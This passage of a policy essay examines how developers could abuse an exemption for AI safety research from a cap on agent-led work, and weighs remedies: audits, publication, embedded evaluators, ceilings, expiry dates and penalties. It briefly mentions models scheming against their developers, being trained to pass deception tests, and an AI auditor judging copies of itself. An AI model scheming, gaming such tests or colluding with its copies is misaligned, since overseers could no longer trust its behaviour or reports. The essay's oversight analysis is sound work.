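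Australia sued Japan in 2010 over its JARPA II whaling programme. On 31 March 2014, the International Court of Justice ruled in *Whaling in the Antarctic*, by twelve votes to four, that the JARPA II permits were not for purposes of scientific research. The judges first asked whether the programme involved scientific research, and found that broadly it did. They then asked whether its design and implementation, including the number of whales killed, were reasonable for achieving Japan's stated aims. They didn't try to establish what Japanese officials really wanted.

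Japan lost on that question for several reasons. It had not seriously studied whether it could get the same data without killing whales. JARPA II had much the same aims as JARPA, which made the doubled catch hard to explain, and Japan launched it before the Commission's scientists had finished reviewing the old programme. Japan also said it could get useful results from its small actual catch, which suggested that it had never needed the large planned one. The programme had no end date. After nearly nine years, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, based on data from nine whales.

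The judges accepted that Japan could sell the meat and spend the money on research, since the convention allows this. But a government could not raise that money by killing more whales than the research reasonably required.

Japan obeyed the ruling and killed no whales in the Antarctic the next summer. In October 2015 it excluded disputes over living marine resources from the cases it lets the Court hear. The following summer it started a redesigned programme with a quota of 333 minke whales a year, and it caught all 333 in each of four seasons. It left the convention in June 2019, stopped hunting in the Antarctic and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

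The Court's test would work well against bundling. Without proving bad faith, an auditor can ask whether a smaller experiment would have answered the safety question, whether the project repeats an earlier one, and what it has produced. Capabilities that a safety project yields as a by-product correspond to the meat sold in the Court's case. The developer could keep them, but could not enlarge the project to get more. The test is weaker against relabelling, because a company can invent a modest safety aim that fits the work it already wants to do.

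The case is more discouraging about enforcement. Japan issued the permits to its own whalers, much as a company would classify its own projects, and the ruling came nearly four years after the lawsuit. AI agents could do a great deal of research in that time. After losing, Japan was also able to design a new programme to meet the test, and later to leave the convention. A company can't escape its country's law as easily, though it might move some of its research abroad.

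### Research tax breaks in China

Tax authorities have long dealt with companies that label ordinary spending as research. The best-known estimate of how much spending is relabelled comes from Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*. (This Chen is not the researcher behind Anthropic's August experiment.) They studied a programme that taxed the profits of high-technology firms at 15% instead of the usual 25%. To qualify from 2008, large firms had to spend at least 3% of their sales on research, medium-sized firms 4% and small firms 6%.

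The lower rate applied to all of a firm's profits as soon as it reached the threshold. Suppose a firm had sales of 300 million yuan and profits of 30 million, and spent 2.9% of its sales on research. Reporting another 0.3 million yuan of research would bring it to 3% and cut its tax by 3 million.

In the tax records, the economists found unusually many firms at or just above each threshold and unusually few just below. Some of those firms might really have done more research. But Chinese accounts list research under administrative expenses, and firms' other administrative expenses, as a share of sales, fell abruptly at the same thresholds. That drop is what we would expect if firms had relabeled office costs as research.

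The drop alone isn't enough to estimate how much of the reported research was false. The economists therefore built a model in which a firm chooses how much to spend on real research, which makes it more productive later, and how much other spending to relabel as research, which carries a cost and doesn't raise productivity. They fitted the model to the tax data and concluded that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported research. This figure depends on the model's assumptions and describes Chinese firms of more than a decade ago, but it is one of the few estimates of how much companies mislabel when a label is worth money.

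If 24.2% of the example laboratory's claimed safety research were relabelled capabilities work, the laboratory would have moved about 64 units, or 8%, of its capabilities work into the exempt category. Its capabilities output would then be 23% higher than with no exemption, about twice the rise under honest use.

An auditor of AI research could use the same method. Suppose a rule exempts projects that raise a general capability score by less than one point. If many projects report gains of 0.9 and hardly any report 1.1, someone is probably adjusting the measurements. The auditor could also look for a kind of work that shrinks when reported safety research grows, as administrative expenses did. Both checks would show whether the problem is large enough to justify a detailed audit, though not which projects are responsible.

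The economists also found that where relabelling is common, a threshold can work better than a credit for every unit of research. Firms that relabel only a little can still claim the credit, so a threshold is better at attracting mainly firms willing to do a substantial amount of research. By analogy, a developer might have to show a minimum amount of real safety research, with named staff and published results, before any of its projects could be exempt.

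### Publishing exempt work

A publication rule like the one for the reserved share of computing power would make relabelling less attractive, because competitors would get whatever the company learned. AI Futures Project also expects the rule to make the worst violations easy to notice.

A company that published relabelled work would still keep the gain, and its rivals would get it too, so an auditor would have to catch the work before publication. Publication doesn't affect staff moves. It makes reuse easier to detect, because outsiders can compare a company's products with its published code, but it also lets everyone else reuse the same material.

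The AI 2040 scenario compares three degrees of openness. Its preferred version would publish nearly all AI research as it happens, including code and experiments, while keeping the models and some of the data secret. In a filtered version, auditors inside a secure site would see everything and the public would get redacted reports. In the most secretive version, researchers and auditors would both stay inside the site and let out almost nothing but finished models. The scenario's planners, who say they are not security experts, very roughly guess that about 67%, 47% and 14% of algorithmic progress, respectively, would leak to secret projects elsewhere.

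AI Futures Project thought full openness made sense as part of a deal between the United States and China. For rules that bind only American companies, it considers publishing everything less desirable and recommends publishing only the safety research.

Companies object to publishing some of the information that outsiders need to check their work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information behind its safety work, such as details of training, could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the company's heavy redactions to METR's October assessment in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of Anthropic's faster AI development would give others "a roadmap" for speeding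 up, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

McCandlish's argument is stronger for capabilities findings than for safety research, but much of the disputed work is both. A company could claim that the details of almost any relabelled project are too dangerous to publish, and in a sense it would be right. An auditor who receives a request to withhold details on those grounds should probably conclude that the project isn't exempt. If a finding would help rivals build more capable models, the agents that produced it were doing at least some capabilities research.

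Some safety research could be misused if published in full. A paper on how to get past a company's defences against bioweapons requests would be dangerous to print, and publishing a test for deception would let any developer train its models to pass it. In these cases, the developer could publish the method and results but give the sensitive parts only to auditors.

Requiring publication as a condition of the exemption could also distort companies' choice of projects. They would have a reason to avoid research that makes their own models look bad, which is some of the most useful safety research.

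### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators can see secret material without publishing it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Checking an exemption would fit this role. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment.

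The two companies have since offered different terms. On 15 October, Anthropic gave a team from METR access to its systems. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Goodfire, Transluce and Apollo Research, which specialises in studying whether models scheme against their developers. Anthropic's terms for METR and OpenAI's terms for Apollo are the easiest to compare.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
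|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Systems | Company laptops and tools, much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, evaluation results and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Only with approved staff, unless OpenAI agrees first |
| Publishing | No prior approval; limited redactions, such as customer data and details of model architecture | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |

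The information on METR comes from CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. According to UA.News, METR is the only organisation in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

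In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who writes as thezvi, welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

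These restrictions make some abuses harder to detect than others. Code and records of computing power would reveal most relabelling and bundling, and the list of a model's training data would reveal much of the reuse. OpenAI says in its announcement *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that assessors may get source code and training data if their evaluation needs them. Staff moves leave little trace in code, so an evaluator would learn about them from staff lists, messages and conversations with the people who moved. OpenAI has limited this kind of access most.

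None of the outside work OpenAI has announced checks how the company classifies its research. Apollo is studying whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR is studying bad behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. Goodfire is studying the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

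Auditing an exemption might not take evaluators much time. If a team of six drew 500 of a developer's exempt tasks at random and spent half an hour on each, they would need about a week. If 24% of the tasks were really capabilities work and the evaluators recognised them all, they would estimate the rate to within about four percentage points. Recognising capabilities work is the hard part, since many tasks would be ambiguous, and a developer could keep its records in a form that makes half an hour too short.

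There is some evidence that evaluators with good access will disagree with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could also say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material.

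The weakness of all these arrangements is that the companies can change them. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's August plan observes that a company can cooperate while the findings have little effect on it, then narrow the access once an audit would restrict its training. Another reader replies that bank examiners have their access by law, so they can arrive unannounced and the bank can't refuse. Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent too, but Anthropic's evaluators have their access by invitation. An exemption that relied on embedded evaluators should make their access a condition of the exemption. If a company restricted the access, its safety research would go back under the cap.

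Evaluators also need to be independent. Anthropic directly funds the work of its evaluator Accenture, and the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports on an open letter in which several evaluators objected to assessors having other major commercial dealings with the companies they examine. A firm that sells a developer's agents to its own clients would have a financial reason not to report that the developer's best-selling feature came out of an exempt safety project.

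Having AI systems do part of the auditing might reduce the conflict between secrecy and inspection. AI Futures Project notes that an AI auditor could read everything, report its conclusion and then have its memory wiped. But that means trusting one model to judge work done by others, possibly by copies of itself.

### Ceilings, capability measurements, expiry dates and penalties

A ceiling on exempt work limits how bad any mistake can be. In the example laboratory, relabelling all the capabilities work would raise capabilities output by 161%, as much as having no cap would. Suppose instead that the regulator exempts at most 200 units of work, the amount of real safety research the laboratory does. At worst, the laboratory fills all 200 exempt units with capabilities work and does its safety research under the ordinary cap. Capabilities output then rises by 37%, and safety output is no higher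 than it would be without the exemption.

In practice a regulator would set the ceiling in computing power, which is easier to measure than work. A ceiling limits relabelling and bundling without anyone having to classify projects, but it also restricts an honest developer that wants to do more safety research. It does little about reuse or staff moves, because both can happen under the ceiling.

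Measuring how fast a developer's models improve would in principle detect all four abuses, since each one makes models improve faster. AI Futures Project suggests tracking an index such as Epoch AI's, with some private tests that companies can't prepare for, and tightening the limits if progress is too fast. But these measurements are imprecise. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the roughly twofold acceleration it found at Anthropic could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. In the example, relabelling a quarter of the capabilities work makes progress only 1.34 times as fast as honest use of the exemption does, so a measurement that uncertain couldn't distinguish the two.

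METR also cautions that its index, which covers tasks that are easy to verify, could overstate the real improvement. Such measurements can still show that an exemption has gone badly wrong, but probably only after the new models exist.

Expiry dates on exemptions would force regulators to review projects again. A regulator might end a project's exemption after six months unless the developer could show safety results in proportion to the number of agents it had used, which is close to what the International Court of Justice asked of Japan's research whaling program. This would catch projects that start as safety research and drift into other work. The deadline would be hard on interpretability and other basic research, where useful results can take years, so a regulator might allow more time for projects that use little computing power.

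Another loophole opens when the cap expires. AI Futures Project worries that during a pause, companies could generate training data and save it for later. Similarly, exempt agents could spend two years building tools, tasks and data that the capabilities team uses as soon as the cap ends. To prevent this, a ban on reusing exempt work would have to outlast the cap.

Penalties matter because auditors won't catch everything. If they find one relabelled project in ten and the developer keeps what it learned, the penalty has to be worth more than ten times the gain to deter relabelling. Fines that large are hard to set because nobody knows what a research result will earn. A regulator could instead restrict the developer's research, by counting each relabelled task as ten or more tasks against its allowance of agent-led capabilities work. Withdrawing the exemption altogether would be simpler,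 but it would also slow the developer's real safety research.

Whistleblowers would raise the chance of detection at little cost, because a whole team usually knows when only its project's name has changed. The AI Futures Project thinks that if the government is willing to punish companies harshly, staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify how a company uses its computing power.

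| Remedy | Relabelling | Bundling | Reuse | Moving staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing exempt work | Removes the advantage over rivals | Outsiders can spot odd experiments | Easier to see, but rivals can reuse it too | No effect |
| Embedded evaluators | Good, with records from before the rule | Good, with experiment plans and computing records | Good for code and data, poor for ideas | Only with access to staff |
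| Ceiling on exempt computing power | Limits the amount | Limits the amount | Little effect | Little effect |
| Measuring capability growth | Late and imprecise | Late and imprecise | Late and imprecise | Late and imprecise |
| Expiry dates | Some effect | Good against drift | Only if the ban on reuse outlasts the cap | No effect |
| Penalties | Depends on detection | Depends on detection | Depends on detection | None, unless the rule forbids it |

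Staff transfers need a separate rule. The regulator could record how many capabilities tasks people directed before the exemption and base the agents' allowance on that number, however many people later join the capabilities teams. In the example, the transferred staff could still do capabilities work themselves without increasing the number of tasks agents may lead. A stricter rule would require the developer to keep a minimum number of people in safety research, which would also help it keep reviewers who understand the work.

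### Who gains commercially

Even with no abuse, an exemption benefits some companies more than others. The example laboratory devotes a fifth of its effort to safety and gets 11% more capabilities output from honest use of the exemption. A laboratory that devoted a twentieth would get 2.5% more. Honest use therefore gives a modest commercial reward to companies that do a lot of safety research, which might be a good thing. Relabelling capabilities work as safety research reverses this, because a company with hardly any safety research has the most capabilities work to relabel and may have no safety staff who would object.

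Companies with the best agents also gain more from an exemption, since it is only useful to a developer whose agents can do the work. Currently, those developers are the frontier companies. A publication requirement would move some of the benefit to their smaller rivals and to foreign competitors, who would get the results without paying for the research.

The auditors have financial interests. Accenture and Anthropic are each expected to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide, and Goodfire will use its own commercial platform in its work for OpenAI. A more complicated exemption creates more work for such firms, so a regulator should be cautious about their advice on how detailed the rules need to be.
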